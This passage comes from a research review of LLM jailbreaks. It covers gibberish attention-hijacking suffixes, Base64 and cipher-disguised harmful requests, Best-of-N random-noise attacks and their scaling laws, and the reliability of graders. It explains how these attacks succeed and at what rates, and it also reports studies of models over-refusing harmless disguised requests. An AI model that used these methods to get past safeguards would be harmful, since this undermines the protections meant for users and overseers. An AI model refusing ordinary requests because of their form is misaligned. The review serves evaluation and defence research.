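They call an overlap of 18% to 43% substantial, whereas Kervadec and colleagues call 13% to 26% low. Both could be right, because the size of an overlap has to be judged against what would be expected by chance. That was below 1% for the ten heads, but Kervadec and colleagues give no such baseline for their units. The Gaperon models had also been trained to respond to their triggers, while OPT had presumably not been trained on anything like its optimised prompts.

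### Gibberish that takes over attention

Some jailbreaks append an optimised gibberish suffix to a harmful request. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif, 2025) examines how these suffixes affect models, mainly Gemma-2-2B. It focuses on the last tokens of the chat template, which come directly before the model's reply.

Attention weights alone don't show how much a token contributes, because the value vectors they multiply differ in size. Suppose one token has a weight of 0.8 and a vector of length 0.1, and another has a weight of 0.2 and a vector of length 2. If the vectors point the same way, the first token contributes 0.08 and the second 0.40, so the token with the smaller weight supplies 83% of the total. Ben-Tov and colleagues therefore used a measure that takes both into account:

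share = (y · Y) / (Y · Y)

Here Y is everything that attention adds to a token's representation in one layer, y is the part that comes from the suffix, and the dot stands for the dot product. The shares of all parts of the prompt add up to 1.

The gibberish suffixes had shares more than 1.5 times as large as those of other added text, including ordinary sentences, formatting instructions and handwritten jailbreaks. In some layers the suffix supplied nearly everything, leaving almost no contribution from the harmful request. Suffixes that worked on many different requests tended to have larger shares (a rank correlation of 0.55 in the layer with the strongest relationship).

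Ben-Tov and colleagues also tested whether this contribution caused the jailbreaks. They took 1,000 successful attacks and prevented the last template tokens from attending to the suffix. Nearly all of them then failed, while blocking other routes from the suffix stopped them only occasionally. In the reverse test, they copied the attention output at the template tokens from successful attacks into failed ones, most of which then succeeded. Weakening the strongest 1% of the contributions from the user's message reduced the success rate from 60% to between 9% and 24% in three models, with little loss of performance on ordinary tasks.

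A gibberish string can also work without receiving much attention when the model writes its answer. Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan (2026), in *Beyond Suffixes*, optimised such strings to go either before or after the request. When the string came after the request, the later layers of Llama 2 attended more to the string than to the request. When it came first, only the earlier layers did so, and most layers attended mainly to the request, even though the attacks had succeeded.

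The order of the tokens may explain this. A request can attend to the gibberish only if the gibberish comes first. In that case, the request's representations can take in information from the gibberish in the early layers, and later layers that attend to the request then receive that information indirectly. If the request comes first, the gibberish has to produce its effect more directly.

Attention weights therefore show which tokens a layer draws on, but not which tokens caused the answer. Similarly, in the experiments with misspelled words, removing the heads that responded most to errors did less damage than removing random ones. Blocking or replacing part of the computation, as Ben-Tov and colleagues did, gives much stronger evidence of causation. Kervadec and colleagues measured only attention weights, so even the narrower attention in OPT-350m doesn't show which tokens made its optimised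 prompts work.

### Low entropy is not calibration

Kervadec and colleagues describe the lower entropy of optimised prompts as a sign of better calibration. They acknowledge in a footnote that they use the word informally, because their measure doesn't compare confidence with accuracy directly. Brom and Weigang (2026), in *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, give the usual definition, which applies to groups of answers. A model is calibrated if 90% of the answers it gives with a confidence of 0.9 are right, and likewise for every other level of confidence.

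Output entropy can't show whether a model is well calibrated. A model that is right 55% of the time, like OPT-350m with continuous prompts, should have an average confidence of about 0.55. With natural logarithms, an entropy of 2.1 fits a distribution that gives 0.55 to the top token and divides the rest equally among 23 others. It also fits one that gives 0.75 to the top token and divides the rest equally among about 470 others, which would be overconfident.

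The OPT models also had no instruction tuning. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) reports that instruction tuning made models more confident without a corresponding gain in accuracy, so low entropy is probably even weaker evidence that a chat assistant's answer is right.

Low entropy also does not show that a model understood the prompt. For example, the continuous prompts drew the most common answer from an untrained network, which had learned nothing that would let it understand a question.

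### Confidence on damaged text

More recent studies have measured confidence and accuracy together, mostly on text with typing errors. Yadav, Patro and Agneeswaran (2026), in *Unsure but Certain*, used GSM8K mathematics problems to compare two ordinary language models with two diffusion models, which fill in hidden tokens across a passage instead of writing strictly from left to right. Swapping some letters in the problems reduced the accuracy of one diffusion model, LLaDA, from 56.0% to 37.3%, but its average confidence only fell from 98.8% to 98.2%.

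To measure calibration, the researchers sorted the answers into groups by confidence and averaged the gaps:

calibration error = Σ (n_b / n) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in group b, and n is the total. LLaDA's calibration error was already 0.43 on clean problems and rose to 0.61 on damaged ones. Llama-3-8B wasn't well calibrated either, with an error of 0.58 on damaged problems.

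A badly calibrated model can still be useful if its right answers have higher confidence than its wrong ones. The next table shows how often a randomly chosen right answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Chance would give 50%.

| Model | Type | Clean problems | Damaged problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA 8B | Diffusion | 66.4% | 57.5% |
| DREAM 7B | Diffusion | 56.5% | 54.0% |
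| Llama-3-8B | Ordinary | 74.1% | 62.8% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Ordinary | 62.4% | 61.2% |

Typing errors made confidence a worse guide to whether an answer was correct in all four models, though only slightly in Qwen. Rescaling LLaDA's confidence reduced its calibration error from 0.61 to 0.13, but couldn't improve how confidence ranked the answers because it kept them in the same order.

Yadav and colleagues suggest that the model turns the damaged text into a coherent problem and then solves that problem consistently. If it has misread the text, it can be confident in an answer to the wrong problem. They didn't test this directly, but it would also explain why careful reasoning doesn't always help after the model misreads a word.

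A simple classifier could use LLaDA's internal representations to distinguish clean from damaged problems almost perfectly, but this was little help in finding wrong answers, since the model still got many damaged problems right. A second classifier, which used the representations of the answer itself, raised the ranking score from 57.5% to 66.5%, so those representations evidently contained some information about correctness that the model's stated probabilities didn't reflect. But this classifier helped on only five of the eleven benchmarks tested.

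Brom and Weigang found similar problems in models that choose among options supplied by the user, such as which command a short message expresses. They used clean text to set a confidence threshold for accepting decisions, so that at least 95% of the accepted decisions would be right. For a fine-tuned model called Laya, accuracy among the accepted decisions usually fell below 95% in 11 of 12 tests with typing noise. The model's overall accuracy had fallen by only a few points, but it made enough of the new errors with high confidence to miss the target.

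A search for the single most harmful typing error in each of 200 Portuguese messages changed the model's decision in 27.5% of cases. Where one or more errors could change the decision, the median confidence on the clean text had been 0.9999. In an English example, the model classified a message as a weather query with a confidence of 0.9993, but classified it as a request to play music when a letter was missing from "temperature".

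Larger models can have the same problem with other kinds of damaged input. *Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark* (2026) tests models that combine several kinds of input, such as text and images. When the researchers corrupted some of the input, Gemini 2.5's accuracy fell from 96.5% to 70.5%, but its average confidence fell only from 99.7% to 98.5%. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised confidence to nearly 100% in six of the eight models tested, however much of the input was corrupted.

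Asking the question repeatedly gives a better warning than the model's confidence in a single answer. Yadav and colleagues had LLaDA answer each damaged problem ten more times and counted how often it repeated its original answer. Ranking answers by that count raised the score from 57.5% to 84.2%, but it required running the model eleven times per problem.

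## Disguised harmful requests: compliance, refusal or misreading

Misreading a damaged mathematics problem leads to a wrong answer, but a model that misreads a disguised harmful request usually gives a harmless answer, which a safety test can easily mistake for a refusal. Developers worry more about a model that understands the disguised request and complies, even though it would have refused the same request in plain English.

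### Mismatched generalisation

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, proposed that this happens because pretraining covers many more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model may learn to follow requests in forms where it never learned to refuse them. They call this mismatched generalisation. Mismatched generalisation would also fit the earlier finding that Babel prompts produced toxic sentences at least as easily as harmless ones.

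The hypothesis predicts where the risk is highest. To give a harmful answer, a model has to read the request and then comply with it:

P(harmful answer) = P(reads) × P(complies | reads)

Suppose a model can read every plain request and complies with 3% of the harmful ones. Disguising the harmful requests raises compliance to 50% of those it can read, but it can read only one in ten. It then gives harmful answers to 5% of the disguised requests. If it could read nine in ten, that figure would be 45%. The risk should therefore be highest for text that a model can still read but no longer recognises as something to refuse.

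Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt tested language models with 32 harmful requests encoded in Base64, a standard code that turns data into letters, digits and a few symbols. They sorted the responses by hand into on-topic answers, refusals and unclear cases, which included misreadings.

| Model | Form of request | On-topic answer | Refusal | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Plain | 3% | 97% | 0% |
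| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Base64 | 3% | 6% | 91% |
| GPT-4 | Plain | 3% | 94% | 3% |
| GPT-4 | Base64 | 34% | 66% | 0% |
| Claude v1.3 | Plain | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Claude v1.3 | Base64 | 38% | 56% | 6% |

GPT-3.5 Turbo didn't give harmful answers more often when requests were in Base64 than in plain text, but only because it couldn't read Base64. The two stronger models, GPT-4 and Claude, could read it and complied with about a third of the requests. However, this test also asked for the answers in Base64. When Wei and colleagues encoded only the request, GPT-4 answered three of the 32 requests and Claude none, so disguising the request had little effect by itself.

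*Three Minds, One Legend* (2025) reports that, as predicted, attacks on Claude 3.7 Sonnet worked best with moderately difficult disguises. When the model could reason first, the most effective disguises were harder.

### Four outcomes instead of two

*Quad-State Safety Evaluation of Open-Weight Large Language Models on Non-Canonical Inputs* (Maddula, 2026) tested five small open models on 300 harmful requests, each in seven written forms. Each of the 10,500 responses received one of four labels: harmful compliance (the model understood the request and gave usable help), safe response (it understood but gave no usable help), comprehension failure (it didn't understand), or indeterminate (the output was empty or unreadable). A simple rule labelled short refusals as safe, and a large language model labelled nearly everything else.

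| Written form | Harmful | Safe | Misread | Harmful, without Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 22.87% | 76.87% | 0.27% | 5.8% |
| Emojis added | 20.27% | 79.60% | 0.13% | 0.7% |
| Invisible characters added | 17.20% | 82.13% | 0.67% | 0.9% |
| Look-alike letters from another alphabet | 16.87% | 76.33% | 6.33% | 6.4% |
| Digits in place of letters | 2.40% | 60.40% | 36.47% | 0.9% |
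| Several changes combined | 2.40% | 62.40% | 34.47% | 0.0% |
| Base64 | 0.13% | 32.93% | 65.60% | 0.2% |

Encoding requests in Base64 cut the share that these models understood and handled safely by more than half. Counting every response without harmful content as a refusal would make the models look safer instead, because the refusal rate would rise from 77.13% to 99.87%.

Maddula used the same requests in every form, and so could follow the 343 that had received harmful answers in plain text. In Base64, the models misread 299 of them, handled only 34 safely and gave indeterminate responses to 10. With digits in place of letters, they misread 242, handled 67 safely and still gave harmful answers to 26.

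The misreadings were often fluent. Mistral 7B wrote that it had decoded a request for ransomware, then produced the opening lines of *Hamlet*. It answered another encoded request with a recipe for tomato sauce. Gemma 3 4B turned a request about making chemicals into plans for a pineapple-themed birthday party.

Misreading a disguised request prevents a harmful answer only until the model can read the text, because the model hasn't refused it. When digits replaced letters, Mistral misread 253 of the 300 requests but gave harmful answers to 25 of the other 47. If a version that could read all 300 complied at the same rate, it would give harmful answers to more than half of them.

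### What the four labels leave open

The study clearly shows that a model can seem safe because it misread a request, but it provides little evidence of models complying with disguised requests that they would refuse in plain text. Mistral produced 85% of the harmful answers, but it had already complied with 91% of the plain requests, so there was little working safety training for a disguise to bypass.

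Gemma 2 9B is a better test because it usually refused plain requests and misread few disguised ones. Its share of harmful answers fell from 12% in plain text to 2.3% with digits and 0.7% in Base64, whereas the hypothesis predicts a rise. The only statistically significant rise in any model was Mistral's, from 91% to 98.7%, when Maddula added emojis. That version also reworded the requests as questions, so the emojis may not have caused the rise.

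Gemma 2 gave two harmful answers in Base64 to requests that it had handled safely in plain text, the pattern that Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt describe. But Maddula collected only one response to each prompt, so two reversals among 300 requests could easily be chance. An attacker who can try repeatedly might find more.

The labels are also least reliable for the texts that are hardest to read. A human annotator checked 29 responses labelled as misreadings of text with digits, Base64 or combined changes, and confirmed 19. Six were actually safe responses, which suggests that the judge overcounts misreadings, and two were harmful answers. Two cases are too few for an estimate, but if the same proportion held for all the misreadings in these three forms, there would be about 140 harmful answers in addition to the 74 that Maddula counted.

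Some refusals may also come from models that misread the prompt. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) left Llama 3.1 8B out of its Base64 test because the model couldn't decode the text. Yet roughly 73% of the same model's responses to Base64 are labeled safe in Maddula's data, even though that label is supposed to require understanding. A short refusal doesn't show whether the model understood the request or just refused something that looked suspicious.

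The tests also used compressed versions of the models, which may read unusual text less well than the originals. Maddula didn't test harmless requests disguised in the same ways. Doing so would have helped show whether the models were refusing the content or the disguise.

### Harmless requests in the same disguise

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, ran this comparison on four models with seven or eight billion parameters. They used 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on similar subjects, and calculated what they call the harm gap:

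harm gap = refusal rate for harmful requests − refusal rate for harmless requests

A large gap means refusals depend on what the user asks for. The table shows refusal rates for requests written in plain text and in look-alike letters, which all four models could usually decode.

| Model | Harmful, plain | Harmless, plain | Harmful, disguised | Harmless, disguised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 92% | 10% | 99% | 99% |
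| Qwen2.5-7B | 92% | 11% | 91% | 30% |
| Tülu-3-8B | 95% | 16% | 93% | 48% |
| Mistral-7B | 38% | 1% | 91% | 63% |

Llama no longer distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones, as its harm gap fell from 82 points to zero, while Qwen kept a gap of 61 points. This difference is hidden when the four models are judged only on disguised harmful requests, where they look about equally safe. Mistral seemed to become much safer, but it also refused most of the harmless requests.

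As is usual in such tests, Zhang and colleagues placed the disguised text inside a message that described it as encoded, and this message, rather than the letters, caused some of the refusals. When they put ordinary text inside the message, Llama refused 83% of the harmless requests, but Qwen refused only 12%. The message also made Mistral refuse more harmful requests in ordinary text. This may partly explain why Mistral gave harmful answers to 59% of requests in look-alike letters in Maddula's test, which used no such message.

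A second set of substitute letters gave a very different result. Llama, Qwen and Tülu could read it perfectly, yet Tülu refused only 44% of the harmful requests and Llama 59%, compared with over 90% in plain text. This is much closer to what mismatched generalisation predicts. But Zhang and colleagues measured only refusals, because their automatic judge of harmful answers also flagged 61% to 70% of the responses to harmless requests in plain text. Some of the responses that weren't refusals may therefore have been harmless. Mistral couldn't read these letters at all and refused every request, so it would rank as the safest model if only refusals were counted.

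Tülu's developers have published versions of the model from successive stages of training, which allowed a more direct test of whether safety training carries over to disguised text. From the first stage to the last, the harm gap grew from 55 to 80 points in plain text and from 20 to 46 points in look-alike letters. Training therefore improved the model's judgement about equally in both forms, leaving it about as far behind on disguised text as before. Refusals of disguised harmful requests fell from 99% to 94%, so a test without harmless requests would not have shown the improvement.

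Evaluations that label misreadings separately still need harmless controls, and the label must cover only misreadings. *TukaBench* (2026), a jailbreak benchmark for African languages, uses "deflected" for irrelevant, incomplete and evasive responses, which groups models that misunderstood the request with models that avoided it.

### Models that read better

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt argue that larger models won't solve the problem, because safety training has to cover each new form of text that a model learns to read. They call for "safety-capability parity", meaning safety mechanisms as sophisticated as the model itself.

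Larger models read disguised text better. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied 28 jailbreaks, 19 of them based on ciphers, to harmless biology questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its normal accuracy, compared with 7.7% for Claude Opus 4.6 at its highest thinking setting. In the transcripts that Zhu and colleagues examined, Opus 4.5 could decode several ciphers that Haiku 4.5 couldn't. Misreading therefore protects a strong model much less, but harmless questions can't show whether the model would also answer harmful ones.

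Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2025), in *Should LLM Safety Be More Than Refusing Harmful Instructions?*, asked models only to decode enciphered texts, some harmless and some harmful. With a simple letter-shift cipher, Claude 3.5 Sonnet recovered 99% of the harmless texts exactly, but only 64% of the harmful instructions. GPT-4o recovered 90% and 76%. The models seem to have failed for different reasons. GPT-4o's versions of the harmful instructions scored 0.95 out of 1 for overlap with the originals, so most of its failures were probably small mistakes. Claude's scored 0.65, about the same as its rate of exact answers, which suggests that it either decoded a text completely or refused. Claude evidently detected harmful content in many of the enciphered instructions, but the task didn't test whether it would carry out the ones it decoded.

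Results for medium-sized models vary widely. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Qwen2.5 models with 14 and 32 billion parameters could decode Base64, and 21% and 18% of their responses, respectively, passed a threshold for harmful content. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) reports a 1.5% attack success rate for the 14B model with Base64. The two studies scored answers differently, so their figures don't show how the risk changed with size. Across the five models in the second study, Base64 and a letter-shift cipher succeeded at most 1.5% of the time, while removing vowels succeeded up to 9% of the time and left the text fairly readable. That fits the predicted peak, but models that answer some harmful plain-text requests would produce a similar pattern.

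Models that decode disguised requests more accurately don't always give more harmful answers. Maddula also ran OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B, but reported the results separately because the model's settings changed during the run. When digits replaced letters, it misread only 4% of the requests and handled 94% safely. *Special-Character Adversarial Attacks on Open-Source Language Model* (2025) found no steady relationship between size and robustness in the DeepSeek family. The family's reasoning models often decoded a request, identified it as possibly harmful, began to comply and then corrected themselves, though the final answer could still contain problematic material.

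Developers can train models to make that check before they answer. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a method that teaches models the text of the company's safety rules and trains them to reason about those rules. In an example covered by The Decoder, a model decoded an encrypted request for help with something illegal, refused, and cited the rules that helping would break. The model applies its rules to the decoded meaning, so in principle it doesn't need separate safety training for every code it can read.

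*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that safety training now works against common disguises. Franco put each of 7,826 harmful requests into six fixed forms, including encodings, ciphers, split text and role-play. Claude Opus 4.8 gave confirmed harmful answers in 0.17% of 46,956 attempts, and Claude Fable 5 in 0.04%. The true rates may be higher, because the final judges saw only responses that a first automatic scorer had flagged.

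Franco's figures don't separate refusals from misreadings. But Opus 4.6 could already answer questions through most of the ciphers that Zhu and colleagues tried, so misreading probably explains little of Opus 4.8's low rate of harmful answers. If these models read most of the disguised requests and still almost never complied, a model can get better at reading such requests without becoming less safe. However, Franco tested only well-known disguises, which developers could have included in safety training, and tried each one only once per request.

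## Random noise and repeated attempts at a jailbreak

In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco tried each fixed disguise once per request. But an attacker can send the same request thousands of times and needs only one harmful answer. The model's answers vary by chance, and random damage to the text also makes each attempt a slightly different prompt.

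### Ten thousand noisy attempts

In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) measured how much repeated attempts with random noise help a jailbreak succeed. Their program randomly shuffles letters, changes capitals and alters characters, but leaves the request readable to people. It sends the result to a model, and a second model grades the answer. If the answer is harmless, the program makes a new noisy version of the original request and tries again, up to N attempts. It doesn't use failed attempts to guide later ones, and it doesn't need the model's weights.

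Hughes and colleagues tested 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test set, at a temperature of 1, with up to 10,000 attempts per request. People then checked every answer that an automated grader had flagged. An answer counted as a success if it gave relevant information, even if the information was incomplete.

The attack succeeded on 89% of the requests with GPT-4o, 78% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 50% with Gemini 1.5 Pro. When given each request once in plain text, Claude gave a harmful answer to one of the 159 (0.6%) and Gemini to none. Newer models have replaced all three.

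The paper puts the success rate after 100 attempts at 41% for Claude and 50% for GPT-4o, but these estimates are probably too high. The program stopped trying each request after its first success, and the researchers shuffled the order of the recorded attempts to estimate what a shorter attack would have achieved. A request that first succeeded on attempt 1,000 therefore counts as having a one-in-ten chance of success within 100 attempts. Requests that succeeded within the first 100 still count in full, so the estimate can't be lower than the share that actually succeeded that early. The figures for 10,000 attempts don't have this problem.

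### Why the noise helps

To separate the effect of noise from that of repetition, Hughes and colleagues also sent each plain request 500 times. With Gemini 1.5 Pro, noisy versions succeeded for 24% of the requests within 500 attempts, about 3.5 times the rate for plain repetition. Hughes and colleagues report 56% for GPT-4o (22 times the plain rate) and 68% for Claude (3.5 times), but they probably swapped the two, because a smooth curve through the results for 100 and 10,000 attempts gives about 69% for GPT-4o and 57% for Claude. The shuffling may also exaggerate the advantage of noise somewhat, because it doesn't affect the final figure for the plain test, which ended at 500 attempts.

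Setting the temperature to 0 removes most of the randomness from the model's output, but the noisy prompts still vary. It lowered the attack's success rate by between 0.7 percentage points (Claude 3 Opus) and 27.7 points (Gemini 1.5 Pro). Repeating plain requests at temperature 0 barely raised the success rate. A developer therefore can't stop this attack by making the model's answers more predictable.

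The researchers then sent each prompt that had worked another 100 times, unchanged. The table shows how often these repeats produced a harmful answer.

| Model | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 46.0% | 51.7% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 44.7% | 50.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 26.4% | 28.7% |
| GPT-4o | 24.3% | 27.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 15.5% | 23.4% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 14.9% | 15.0% |

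A successful prompt usually failed when repeated at temperature 1. At temperature 0, most prompts either kept working or kept failing. Hughes and colleagues conclude that the attack exploits randomness instead of finding reliable harmful patterns. But for a request that needed 1,000 attempts, a new noisy version has perhaps a 0.1% chance of success, and even the lowest repeat success rate in the table is far above that. So some noisy versions are probably much more effective than others, and the search finds them by trying enough versions.

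Nobody has found a visible feature that the effective versions share. Hughes and colleagues gave models lists of successful and unsuccessful prompts, and the models couldn't describe a difference. The noise that worked also wasn't clearly related to the subject of the request.

Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, found that noisy versions of the same request differ inside small open models in ways that help predict how often each version succeeds as a jailbreak. A simple linear predictor, trained on the internal representation of the prompt's last token, accounted for 69% of the variation in success rates before the model had written a word. Most of the experiments added noise to the embeddings rather than the letters, so the result may not fully carry over to typed text.

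Noise may also work because safety training covers damaged text less well, as the previous section discussed. Both explanations can be true, because each new version is another chance to find text that the model can read but doesn't refuse.

### The arithmetic of trying again

If every attempt has the same chance p of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in N attempts is

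P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

An attacker who keeps trying can jailbreak even a model that nearly always refuses. If each attempt independently has a 0.1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 9.5% after 100 attempts, 63% after 1,000 and more than 99.99% after 10,000.

However, requests differ in difficulty. Hughes and colleagues found that requests needing many attempts on one model tended to need many on others, with rank correlations typically between 0.6 and 0.8. Suppose that half the requests in a test have a 1% chance of success per attempt and the other half have a 0.001% chance.

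| Attempts | Easier half | Harder half | All requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.001% | 0.5% |
| 100 | 63% | 0.1% | 32% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 1% | 50% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 9.5% | 55% |
| 100,000 | 100% | 63% | 82% |

If every request had the average chance of 0.5%, the success rate would be 39% after 100 attempts and nearly 100% after 10,000. The mixture reaches only 55% after 10,000 attempts because many of the harder requests still fail. The average success rate of a single attempt is therefore not enough to predict the result of a long attack.

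The same problem affects Franco's rate of 0.17% per attempt for fixed disguises on Claude Opus 4.8. If every request had that chance, 100 independent attempts at each would succeed at least once on about 16% of requests. If instead 1% of requests had a 17% chance and the rest had none, the average would be the same, but repeated attempts could never succeed on more than 1% of requests.

Real tests can be closer to the second case. *V³AST-Bench* (2026) attacked AI coding agents four times in each combination of task, model and supporting software. The share of combinations with at least one successful attack rose from 46.0% with one run to 55.0% with four. If every attempt had an independent 46% chance of success, the share would have reached 91%. In most combinations, the attacks evidently either succeeded nearly every time or failed nearly every time.

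### The fitted power law

Hughes and colleagues found that their results followed a simple curve:

−log(success rate) = a N^(−b)

This is a power law, so multiplying N by ten always multiplies the left side by the same factor. With natural logarithms, the left side is 0.89 for Claude's 41% after 100 attempts and 0.25 for its 78% after 10,000, so b is about 0.28. If the curve continued, a 90% success rate would take about 220,000 attempts. When the researchers fitted the curve to the first 1,000 attempts and used it to predict the result at 10,000, the average error for text was 4.4 percentage points.

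The slow curve is puzzling at first because, for any single request, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially. If p is 10%, each further attempt removes a tenth of the remaining chance. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) explained the slow curve by averaging over requests of different difficulty.

One can see the effect in a simple case where the values of p are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The average share of requests that survive N attempts is then

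∫₀¹ (1 − p)^N dp = 1 / (N + 1)

About 9% of requests have not been jailbroken after 10 attempts, 1% after 100 and 0.1% after 1,000. Each request's chance of resisting every attempt falls exponentially, but the average falls much more slowly because the easy requests are jailbroken early, and those that remain have ever smaller values of p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds.

Schaeffer and colleagues proved a general version of this. A power law with exponent b appears for large N if the density of requests near p = 0 is proportional to p^(b−1) and, under mild conditions, only if it is. When b is below 1, as for Claude, the density rises as p approaches 0, so very hard requests are common. They also used the theorem to explain why the success rate for Llama 3 8B rose faster than a power law. The attack succeeded on every request within the limit, so there were no very hard requests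 to slow the rise.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, turned the explanation into a forecasting method. They assumed that p follows a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, and estimated its shape from n attempts at each request. Their forecast for N attempts is

success after N = 1 − (1 − success after n) × (n / N)^α

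α describes how common very hard requests are, and a smaller α means the success rate rises more slowly with repeated attempts. If 60% of requests succeed within 100 attempts and α is 0.4, the forecast success rate within 1,000 attempts is 1 − 0.4 × 0.1^0.4, or 84%.

Across twelve combinations of attack, model and grader, forecasts that used 100 attempts to predict the success rate at 1,000 were off by an average of 1.7 percentage points. A simpler method, which uses each request's observed success rate as its true rate, was off by an average of 12.0 points. It gives a request with no successes in 100 attempts no chance of ever succeeding, so it underestimates how often long attacks succeed.

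The experiments also extended the results of Hughes and colleagues to a somewhat newer model, GPT-4.1-mini. After 1,000 attempts, random noise succeeded on 93% of HarmBench requests according to one grader and 89% according to another. An attack that uses a trained model to write suffixes did better than noise on the first attempt, but it fell behind by the fifteenth and reached only 72% to 75%.

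### A dispute about the exponent

Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, argue that the form of the curve depends on how strong the attack is. Without an optimised attack string, or with a weak one, they find that the share of surviving requests falls as a power of the number of attempts k. A strong string adds an exponential factor:

share surviving ≈ C k^(−ν) e^(−μk)

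In their account, μ is above zero when even the safest request has some minimum chance of a harmful answer. They report this fall, which is faster than a power law, for a small Llama model, while a stronger OpenAI model under attack still approximately followed a power law.

Biroli argues that the exponent isn't fixed, because the difficulty of requests follows a different distribution. If the logarithm of p follows a bell curve, extremely hard requests are rarer than a power law requires, and the exponent keeps rising as the attack continues. Making ten times as many attempts leaves 40% of the surviving requests if the exponent is 0.4, but only 1% if it is 2.

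Biroli tested this with 400 harmful requests and up to 10,000 noisy versions of each. The measured exponent rose from about 0.1 at two attempts to above 2 between 100 and 1,000 attempts, without levelling off. This continued rise is evidence against a power law, though a rise at small N alone would not be, since even 1/(N + 1) takes a few attempts to settle into one. The forecasts are further evidence. Biroli fitted the formulas to results for up to 100 noisy versions of each request, with 300 sampled answers per version, and then predicted attacks with up to 10,000 versions on two Qwen models. The new formula typically misjudged the surviving share by a factor of about 1.2, while the beta distribution of Feng and colleagues was off by factors of about 1.7 and 2.

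Biroli attributes the exponential fall in these experiments to the limited number of requests in the test. In the half-and-half example above, the easier requests have all succeeded by 10,000 attempts. The remaining requests all have the same p, so the number of failures has to fall exponentially. With real data, the same happens once only the hardest request is left. To check this, Biroli repeated the analysis on smaller random sets of requests, and the exponential fall began earlier. This explains Biroli's own curves, but Biroli didn't test the optimised strings that Halder and colleagues used, so it doesn't rule out a real change under those strings.

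If the exponent keeps rising, a fixed power law fitted to a short test will underestimate the success rate of a long attack. Hughes and colleagues' forecasts were too low for models with high final success rates, but their shuffling method could also have caused this, because it exaggerates early success and so flattens the curve. Three of Feng and colleagues' four forecasts for random noise were also too low. But Biroli's models had only three to nine billion parameters, and nobody has shown how the exponent behaves in the largest models.

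### What counts as a success

All these curves depend on a grader, and a grader's errors accumulate in the same way as an attacker's successes. If a grader wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000, it will report a jailbreak for 9.5% of requests after 100 attempts and for nearly all of them after 10,000, even if the model never gives a harmful answer. So it matters that people checked the flagged answers in the original Best-of-N study. But the program had often already stopped at a false alarm, so it never made later attempts that might have worked. Hughes and colleagues think this explains why success seemed to level off for Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.

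Biroli's first grader flagged 4.4% of the answers as unsafe, and the second flagged 0.3% of the same answers. In a blind check, a human reviewer agreed with only 14% of the first grader's flags and 79% of the second's. Biroli's formula also gave the better forecasts with the second grader, so the first grader's false alarms don't explain its advantage, although they do affect the absolute success rates.

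Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, compared graders on eight attacks against three small open models. The simplest grader counted any answer without a listed refusal phrase as a success. Another used a language model to rate how specific (s) and how convincing (c) an answer was, each from 1 to 5, and combined the ratings:

score = (s + c − 2) / 8

A refusal scored 0, and a score above 0.5 counted as a success. By the first grader's scores, translating requests into less common languages succeeded 96.0% of the time, the highest rate among the eight attacks. By the second grader's scores, it succeeded 2.7% of the time, the lowest rate. In 31 of 50 final answers, one model had only translated the request back into English, so a failure to understand the request had counted as a jailbreak.

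The number of attempts changed the ranking too. On Vicuna, an attack that repeatedly rewrites the request beat a science-fiction scenario by 32 percentage points when it could collect up to 25 answers and the scenario only one. When both could collect five, the rewriting attack trailed by 50 points. The second test also gave the rewriting attack fewer separate searches, so the number of answers doesn't fully explain the reversal.

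Nguyen and colleagues also sent 50 plain requests to Llama 2 100 times each. With one attempt per request, neither grader had found any successes. With 100 attempts, the refusal-phrase grader reported success on every request and the language-model grader on half. Some of the answers were incoherent or unrelated to the request.

The same automatic grader can give different verdicts on the same answer. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026), in *The Great Pretender*, had graders judge each answer ten times and counted a success only if all ten verdicts were "harmful". This lowered reported success rates by 12 to 24 percentage points compared with a single verdict. The rates didn't drop when the grader's temperature was 0, so the grader's randomness caused the difference.

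Requiring ten identical verdicts may be too strict, since an answer that a grader labels harmful 90% of the time would get ten harmful verdicts in a row only 35% of the time. Monteuuis and colleagues also argue that a jailbreak prompt should count only if it works repeatedly. That standard suits someone who wants a dependable prompt, but it would exclude most of the prompts in the table above, even though each had already produced the one answer an attacker needed.

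The rate of unsafe answers under attack should also be compared with the rate for plain requests. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, found that eight open models gave unsafe answers to 11.08% of plain requests and 18.65% of the same requests under attack. Three of the models gave fewer unsafe answers under attack. These models may have resisted the attacks, but they may also have misread the altered requests or refused them because of their form.

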